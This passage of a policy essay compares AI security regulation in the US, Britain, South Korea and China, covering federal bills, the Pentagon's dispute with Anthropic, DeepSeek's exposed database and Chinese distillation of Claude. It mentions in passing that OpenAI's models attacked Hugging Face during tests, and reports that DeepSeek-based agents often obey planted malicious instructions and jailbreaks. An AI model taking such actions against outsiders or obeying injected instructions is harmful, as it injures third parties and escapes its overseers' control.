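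A system of this kind gives the government power without the other elements on RAND's list. Developers don't know what they must do to comply, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat developers equally. Members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department to identify its legal authority and share its technical evaluations and criteria (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). In August, a letter from the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand (2026) gave the administration 30 days to explain its standards for restricting a model. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked the president to publish the confidential review framework.

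The administration can reasonably defend one emergency order by saying that it had to act in June with whatever law was available, but that is also a reason for Congress to write a better law.

### Three proposals in Congress

Eleven AI bills had passed committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 4 December Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

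The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three proposals and has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Both bills leave the testing to independent organisations. Under the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before staff or the public could use them. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, which would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It is the only proposal with a Republican backer.

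Of the three, SAFE comes closest to RAND's first model because it combines standards, government testing and penalties. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but SAFE's main fault is that most other measures would not start for 18 months.

The July version of FRONTIER is one example of a carefully limited emergency power, with protections for developers that Anthropic did not have in June. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Other federal officials could not use other means to restrict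 a model on the same grounds.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* questions whether the office would have enough capacity to implement that version of the bill. The largest developers would also have hired their own verifiers, giving the verifiers the same reason to be lenient as the assessors whom cloud suppliers pay. However, the bill required government auditors to report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containment (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

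### Britain and South Korea

Britain published a Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal, and include staff training, threat modelling and the secure retirement of old models. The code is voluntary. It has had more influence through the European standards body ETSI, which turned it into a technical standard that buyers in any country can write into a contract.

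South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and to have a system for responding to safety incidents. The largest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. That is very little money for a frontier developer, but the law may still matter to a company that wants the Korean government's goodwill.

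### The government as a customer

A government that buys AI can set conditions without passing a new law. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A buyer as large as the Pentagon can ask for security that few private customers would demand.

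Existing rules cover only part of the risk. Federal agencies can use commercial models through approved cloud services, but Mitch and colleagues point out that developers need not apply the same controls to the systems where they build the models. Someone could therefore tamper with a model during training, before those controls apply. RAND's second policy model would extend the cloud approval programme to developers and add regular outside audits.

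Procurement conditions, like the grant conditions that bind universities, apply only to those who want the money, and a frontier developer has many other customers. If the conditions are too strict, a company may decline the contract and keep its weaker security. Small suppliers that want the work may still have to give it up. Start-ups with fewer than 50 employees told the government that its rules for defence contractors were a serious barrier, and officials responded with free advice and training.

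### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow every lawful military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Congress created that status for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage or spy on government systems. It prevents contractors from using the supplier's products in their work for the Pentagon.

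The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the president's order and the designation under one statute. She found that Anthropic was likely to prove that the government had punished it for publicly criticising the Pentagon, which the First Amendment forbids. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case. It treated Anthropic's losses as mainly financial and was reluctant to interfere with military purchasing during an armed conflict. Neither interim ruling settled whether the designation was lawful.

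The Pentagon had a serious argument that commanders need to know a supplier won't change or withdraw a model during an operation because it dislikes how the military is using it. But a buyer who finds a supplier's terms unacceptable usually buys from someone else, and the Pentagon did so. Anthropic was not among the eight companies in May. The designation went further, because it also affected Anthropic's dealings with other contractors.

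The government's own behaviour makes the security reason harder to accept. In April Anthropic gave its most capable hacking model, Mythos Preview, to the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. The agency would probably not have wanted the model if it feared sabotage by the company.

Using a security label as leverage in a contract dispute also harms security. A warning about a supplier is useful because buyers believe officials have found a threat. If officials also issue warnings to win such disputes, buyers have to guess whether a warning reflects a threat. Other developers may conclude that openly restricting the military use of their models is dangerous, or that it is safer not to work for the government at all.

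### Who writes the rules

Critics of AI regulation fear capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. There is some evidence for this. In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder than before to stop a dangerous release. OpenAI has published its own blueprint for a federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the blueprint's most important parts, including audits and a security test for government suppliers, rely on methods that do not yet exist.

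Companies know most about how their systems work, so excluding them from the drafting would not solve the problem. RAND's historical examples don't clearly favor either industry or government as the drafter. The grid industry's own cybersecurity standards left out some recommended practices, while the government's guidance for chemical plants went out of date. The grid eventually reached a good compromise, in which the industry drafts the standards and a federal regulator approves and enforces them. AI companies could likewise do much of the writing of technical rules without also deciding whether they have complied.

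### Costs to small firms, universities and national competitiveness

Large companies can benefit from strict rules if small rivals can't afford to follow them. Most of the laws and bills try to avoid this with thresholds. The July version of FRONTIER covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and applied its heavier duties only to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Hardly any university or start-up comes near that. RAND's first model would require even developers of models trained with fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to register them, meet basic standards and certify their own compliance. This could burden many university laboratories for little gain in security.

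High thresholds, by contrast, miss more models as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, as it did between 2012 and 2023, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take a tenth of that in about 27 months. A smaller company could then build an equally capable model without any of these duties. The July version of FRONTIER let officials raise its threshold but not lower it. A regulator that could do both, based on tests of what models can do, would protect small developers of harmless models better than a fixed threshold would.

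Rules may also slow American companies while Chinese rivals continue. Newsday reported that Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version of the June order because he did not want to endanger the country's lead. That is a good reason to avoid long reviews but a weaker reason to avoid security standards, because a foreign state that steals a leading model ends that lead at once.

### Whether self-regulation is enough

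Companies have more money and expertise than any regulator, and they already want to protect their secrets. They can also act faster than Congress. OpenAI tightened its isolation and monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, while the most ambitious bill would need a year and a half after it passed. Supporters of self-regulation can fairly say that a law written in 2024 would have missed most of what went wrong in 2026.

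But OpenAI acted after its models had harmed another company, and it had let the tests continue when only its own staff knew of the danger. Developers also set different thresholds and choose different protections, so the most careful company bears costs that its rivals avoid. California's answer is to legally require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. This keeps much of the flexibility of a voluntary promise, but a company can limit its legal duties by promising less.

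The size of the penalty also matters. In the earlier invented example, moving from SL4 to SL5 cost a developer $1.6 billion a year more than it saved. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not change that decision. Even if a European fine of 3 per cent of turnover were certain, it would cover the gap only for a company with a turnover above about $53 billion. A delayed release could cost a frontier developer far more than either fine, so the power to block a model, which all three federal proposals contain, is likely to influence security spending more.

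## China: security where the state directs companies and universities

In China the state can order AI companies to do much of what the US government can only ask of them. China's private AI companies still compete fiercely with one another. A Communist Party committee leads each public university, and the industry ministry that regulates technology companies also runs Beihang University and the Beijing Institute of Technology. The *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets*, in LexisNexis China's English text, puts the Party in charge of protecting secrets nationwide.

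The division between industry, academia and government therefore only partly applies in China. Chinese companies and universities still attract different attackers and can afford different protection, but neither has much power to refuse an official demand. But the state doesn't control everything they do. In September 2026 a regulator was reportedly investigating two leading developers for sending Chinese users' data to an American rival.

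### Binding laws and an advisory framework

The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, covers anyone who runs a network, so a university has the same basic duties as an AI company. Both must protect their systems, keep network logs for at least six months, report incidents and give technical help to the police and state security agencies. Amendments that took effect in January 2026 raised the fines and widened the law's reach abroad, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). They also added an article on AI, which some lawmakers, local governments and members of the public had requested (Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*). The article commits the state to supporting AI research and supervising AI's risks, but gives companies no specific new duties.

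Under the Data Security Law of 2021, organisations must protect the data they handle and tell users and the authorities about leaks. They may not give data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without official approval.

China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, potentially goes further than the American classification rules, which normally don't cover a company's privately funded work. The Chinese definition covers matters with a vital bearing on national security and interests, regardless of who funds them, so officials could in principle classify a private company's training method. They would have to follow legal procedures, and agencies with the power to classify must keep lists of secret matters, according to China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024). People whose posts involve state secrets need approval to travel abroad, and restrictions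 continue for a time after they leave those posts. These restrictions apply to a professor on a secret defence project, but not to an engineer at a chatbot company unless officials have designated the post.

| Text | Whom it covers | Main security duty | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cybersecurity Law** | Anyone who runs a network | Protect systems, keep logs, report incidents | Binding |
| **Data Security Law** | Anyone who handles data | Protect data, report leaks | Binding |
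| **State Secrets Law** | Organisations and staff with access to state secrets | Limit access, get approval for foreign travel | Binding |
| **Vulnerability rules (2021)** | Makers of network products, and researchers | Makers report flaws to the industry ministry within two days; researchers delay publication | Binding |
| **Generative AI measures (2023)** | Services offered to the public in China | Many must pass a security assessment and register | Binding |
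| **AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025)** | Developers, providers and users of AI | Reduce risks at each stage of a system's life | Advisory |

The generative AI measures exempt research that nobody offers to the public, so a university laboratory can build a model without registering it.

The vulnerability rules differ most from practice elsewhere. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used worldwide, and reported it to the foundation that maintains it, as coordinated disclosure requires. But the company did not promptly tell the industry ministry, which suspended it from an information-sharing partnership for six months. Early reports help the state to warn Chinese organisations, but they may also help its hackers. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the Ministry of State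 Security, an intelligence agency, had access to flaws reported under the rules.

The AI Safety Governance Framework covers dangers that China's older laws hardly mention. China's main AI standards body published version 2.0 in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds growing concern in the framework about the abuse of open models and loss of control over AI, alongside the Party's long-standing concern with the content that information systems produce. The framework also contains technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

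No company can be fined for ignoring the framework itself. But SESEC expected new Chinese standards to follow the first version closely and future AI laws to refer to it, so developers have reason to treat it as a preview of their duties. According to *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), the government drafted version 2.0 with research organisations and leading companies. Western governments also consult companies, but a Western company can more safely criticise the result in public, as Meta did with the European code.

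### DeepSeek's exposed database

DeepSeek, a private company founded by the hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng, became famous in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model that reasons through problems in steps. On 29 January the security firm Wiz reported finding a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats, secret keys and details of internal systems.

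According to Wired, the researchers did not know whom to tell, so they wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile they could find or guess. They got no reply, but somebody closed the database within half an hour. Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, told Reuters that the database had been so easy to find that Wiz was probably not the first to find it.

DeepSeek repaired the fault much faster than the companies that ignored Boucher and his colleagues, but the repair was also easier, because the database had an obvious owner and only needed to be taken offline. Leaving a sensitive database without a password is an elementary failure of security that doesn't meet even SL1 on RAND's scale. It happened although the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law had both been in force for years. DeepSeek does not appear to have published an account of the exposure, and no Chinese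 regulator appears to have announced a penalty, so users can't tell whether anyone else copied their chats.

Later findings about DeepSeek mostly concern its products, and none shows how well it protects its unreleased models. In April 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator said the company had sent Korean users' data to firms in China and the United States without their consent. That September CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. With a common jailbreak, the model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI has a mandate to promote American AI, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

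### How open weights change the threat model

Many Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models. DeepSeek, for example, released R1's weights under a licence that lets others copy, change and sell the model. Because anyone can download a released model, nobody needs to steal it, and its developer doesn't need most of the protection described in RAND's report on weights. Releasing a model leaves other risks in place and makes some of them worse.

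| Risk | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| **Theft of the released weights** | A central worry | No longer matters |
| **Tampering** | An attacker has to reach the developer's systems or suppliers | Anyone can alter a copy and offer it to others |
| **Misuse** | The developer can watch requests and close accounts | Users can remove safeguards, and the developer can't recall the model |
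| **Leaks of users' data** | Depends on the company that runs the service | None to the developer if users run the model themselves |
| **Leaks of unreleased work** | Next model, training methods, data | The same |

A user can guard against altered copies of a model by comparing the file's cryptographic hash with the one the developer published. A match proves that the file hasn't changed since its release, but someone could still have corrupted the model during training.

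Running the model locally protects users from a leak like DeepSeek's. A hospital that ran R1 on its own computers had no chats in the exposed database, and Hugging Face kept its stolen credentials private by running GLM-5.2 locally. But most people use DeepSeek through its app, which gives them no more protection than a closed model would.

Misuse is harder to deal with when a model's weights are open. If Anthropic discovers a new jailbreak, it can update the classifiers around Fable 5 for every customer. An open-weight developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the old one will keep it, so testing before release is more important.

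Releasing weights also changes what a foreign rival would want to steal. The released model reveals its structure, but not everything about the training data, the failed experiments or the plans for the next version. Only a few researchers know much of this, which may explain why the Chinese government is so concerned about where they go.

### Travel limits on researchers and executives

Chinese officials have begun to require some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before they travel abroad, according to Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* of 26 May 2026. China had long applied such limits to nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies. Bloomberg's sources said officials were now choosing whom to restrict by their importance to the country, not just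 by their rank or employer. Some engineers previously had to report their trips but did not need permission.

In September Bloomberg reported that the travel limits had spread to families. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips, according to a summary of the story by 黃 (2026), *怕都跑去美國？*, for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. This is not a blanket ban, and it was unclear whether the same rule applied to every restricted person's family.

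Both reports rest on unnamed sources. In May the industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. Many later articles repeat Bloomberg's account, so they add little support. However, other news organisations have reported related measures. The Wall Street Journal wrote in 2025 that officials had told AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Financial Times reported that China had barred two co-founders of Manus, an AI company that moved to Singapore, from leaving the country while officials investigated its $2 billion sale to Meta. Some staff at private companies probably need permission to travel, but nobody outside the government knows how many.

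Exit bans are much better documented because the rules are public. A State Council regulation took effect on 15 September 2026, and Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the text in Chinese and English. Ministries may stop a citizen from leaving for breaking rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The regulation limits some other exit bans to between six months and three years but sets no limit for this one. Officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. They might well apply that exception to an AI engineer.

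Song and Guan, of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, conclude that officials may not ban anyone under this provision solely because of their occupation or employer. They also distinguish a formal ban, which border officers enforce, from an employer's internal rules on approval and passports. The reported approval system selects people for their importance, so it must rest on something else, such as secrecy rules, broader powers in the exit law or informal pressure on employers. The technology provision also doesn't explain why a spouse would need permission, because it applies to a person who has broken the rules.

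### What the US government could ask of private staff

The US government has no general power to require private engineers to get permission before going on holiday abroad. In 1964, in *Aptheker v. Secretary of State*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that denied passports to members of communist organisations. In 1981 the Court let the government revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing agents abroad. To stop an engineer from travelling, the government therefore needs a more specific reason than the engineer's valuable knowledge.

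American officials can control what an engineer does abroad more easily than whether the engineer travels. Export law may require a licence to share controlled technology. Since October 2022, Americans have also needed a licence to support the production of certain advanced chips in China, even if they bring no American equipment. That rule led some American staff to stop working for Chinese chipmakers, but they could still visit China.

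People with security clearances accept stricter terms. They must report foreign travel, and some need approval for it. Clearances are required for particular work, which an engineer can refuse. The NSA's reported proposal to require clearances for sensitive cryptography research would bring some private staff under these rules, narrowing the difference from China. Those staff could still change jobs, and a court could hear a complaint about how officials had used their powers.

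The Chinese exit ban for breaking technology rules has a similar purpose to American export enforcement. An American court can take away a defendant's passport before trial to prevent flight, but the Chinese regulation lets a ministry impose the ban itself, indefinitely and sometimes without giving reasons. The reported approval system is further from American practice because it applies to people who are not accused of anything.

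### Why researchers regard distillation as ordinary

American companies accuse Chinese developers of copying their models through distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google named the technique in 2015, building on earlier academic work. A teacher might give a photograph a 90 per cent chance of showing a cat, 9 per cent a lynx and 1 per cent a lorry. A student trained to match all three numbers, rather than only the label "cat", also learns that cats look more like lynxes than lorries. A small model can therefore gain much of a large one's ability from fewer examples.

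Chat services usually return text without the full set of probabilities, but a developer can train a student model on the text alone. In 2023 Stanford researchers did this to make Alpaca, an early academic chatbot, for less than $600, using 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. DeepSeek used R1 to train six smaller models, and R1's licence allows anyone else to do the same.

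The dispute over distillation is about permission and deception. American developers forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic does not sell to China. A Chinese laboratory can distil R1 with DeepSeek's permission, but one that opens thousands of accounts under false names to query Claude does so without Anthropic's consent.

### The numbers alleged

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune (2026)). In September it accused seven Chinese developers of secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude and harvesting the answers. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*,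 puts the total at roughly 190 million exchanges.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 | Period, where stated |
|---|---|---|
| **Alibaba** | More than 151 million | May to July |
| **Moonshot** | About 23 million | May to July |
| **DeepSeek** | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| **Zhipu** | 3.4 million | |
| **Xiaomi** | Just over 400,000 | |

Anthropic also accused MiniMax and SenseTime. In one ten-day period, it counted almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot across 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, so a security team that looked at any one of them might have taken it for an ordinary customer's.

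Anthropic made the accusation, and only Anthropic can see its logs. The counts also don't measure how much the Chinese models improved. If a developer was relaying its customers' questions, much of the traffic may have served to answer them, with training data as a further benefit. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks come to about ten a second, a rate that either a busy chatbot or a training programme could produce.

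US agencies support the general accusation. In early September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation and judged that they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Anthropic's report also names five of them, one under its newer name, Z.ai. The sixth is StepFun. The agencies called distillation a legitimate and useful research technique, but wrote that these campaigns formed the core of the companies' development strategy. Counts of requests alone can't establish that claim, which is much stronger than saying the companies broke their suppliers' terms.

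### Replies and countermeasures

The Chinese government rejected the accusations without addressing the numbers. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning credited the country's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation and asked the United States to stop smearing China, according to *媒體：中國調查深度求索與月之暗面數據安全問題* (2026), a report from the Russian state agency Sputnik (俄羅斯衛星通訊社).

DeepSeek had given a more specific answer about R1 during peer review of a paper on the model, which Nature published in September 2025. It said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although its base model might have absorbed AI-written text from the internet. The US agencies contradict this, saying DeepSeek's campaigns helped to train R1. Neither side has published enough for outsiders to settle the question.

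Critics of the American companies also ask why copying a model's answers is worse than training on other people's books and websites. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. That weakens its moral position but does not excuse the use of false accounts.

Anthropic had already barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from its services in September 2025. It reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it had disrupted the operations, strengthened its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. The agencies published recommended defences for other developers. Stricter checks on accounts may also catch academics, since a researcher who sends a model thousands of systematic questions to test its safety can look much like a distiller.

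The Cyberspace Administration of China, which licenses AI services and polices data exports, responded by summoning all seven companies that Anthropic had named, then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot. The original report, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, cites people with knowledge of the matter. As of 22 September, the regulator had not decided on any penalty and neither company had commented.

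According to the Russian news agency Sputnik, officials feared that the companies had exposed sensitive military, police and corporate data to the United States. Alibaba allegedly sent Claude more than six times as many requests as Moonshot, but was not the focus. One of the reporters, quoted by Stan, attributes that choice to the examples in Anthropic's report. If these accounts are right, the regulator was more concerned about Chinese companies exposing data than about their copying. It also acted within two weeks on evidence from an American company. Nobody outside the government knows whether the regulator's own supervision had noticed anything.

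### Whether state direction improves security

Chinese experts present the new exit rules as protection for citizens. Guo Yongliang, a professor at the China People's Police University, argues in China Daily's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) that the rules help keep citizens safe throughout a journey and give them clearer ways to seek redress. Much of the regulation does concern visas, travel agents and warnings about dangerous destinations. Song and Guan write that it is meant to balance openness and security, though they also advise technology companies to review what their staff may disclose abroad.

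Chong Ja Ian, of the National University of Singapore, is more worried about official discretion. He told AFP that the relevant activities "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders will learn how China uses the power only when they see actual cases (AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). The campaign group Human Rights in China points out that, under the regulation, embassies and provincial governments also help to judge what citizens have done abroad (HRIC (2026)).

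State direction has advantages for security. A Chinese regulator can question a company's executives in its offices within days, whereas Senator Hawley had to send OpenAI a letter and wait. Chinese law also requires both universities and companies to meet basic standards, and a ministry can collect information about flaws that competitors would hide from one another. But security officials and the public may want different things. DeepSeek's users would benefit from a public account of the exposed database, but a government can enforce its data laws without publishing one. Independent researchers are less able to provide such an account, because the vulnerability rules restrict what they may publish and whom they may tell.

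The travel limits probably make some leaks less likely, because a researcher who stays at home can't accept a job in California or talk too freely at a conference there. But they don't prevent leaks through an unprotected database or a chatbot that forwards users' questions abroad, and they take away chances to learn from foreign colleagues. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious engineers may leave China earlier in their careers, before they become important enough for officials to stop them. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* advises democracies to keep their researchers through better funding, a sense of civic purpose and carefully designed research security instead of copying these controls.
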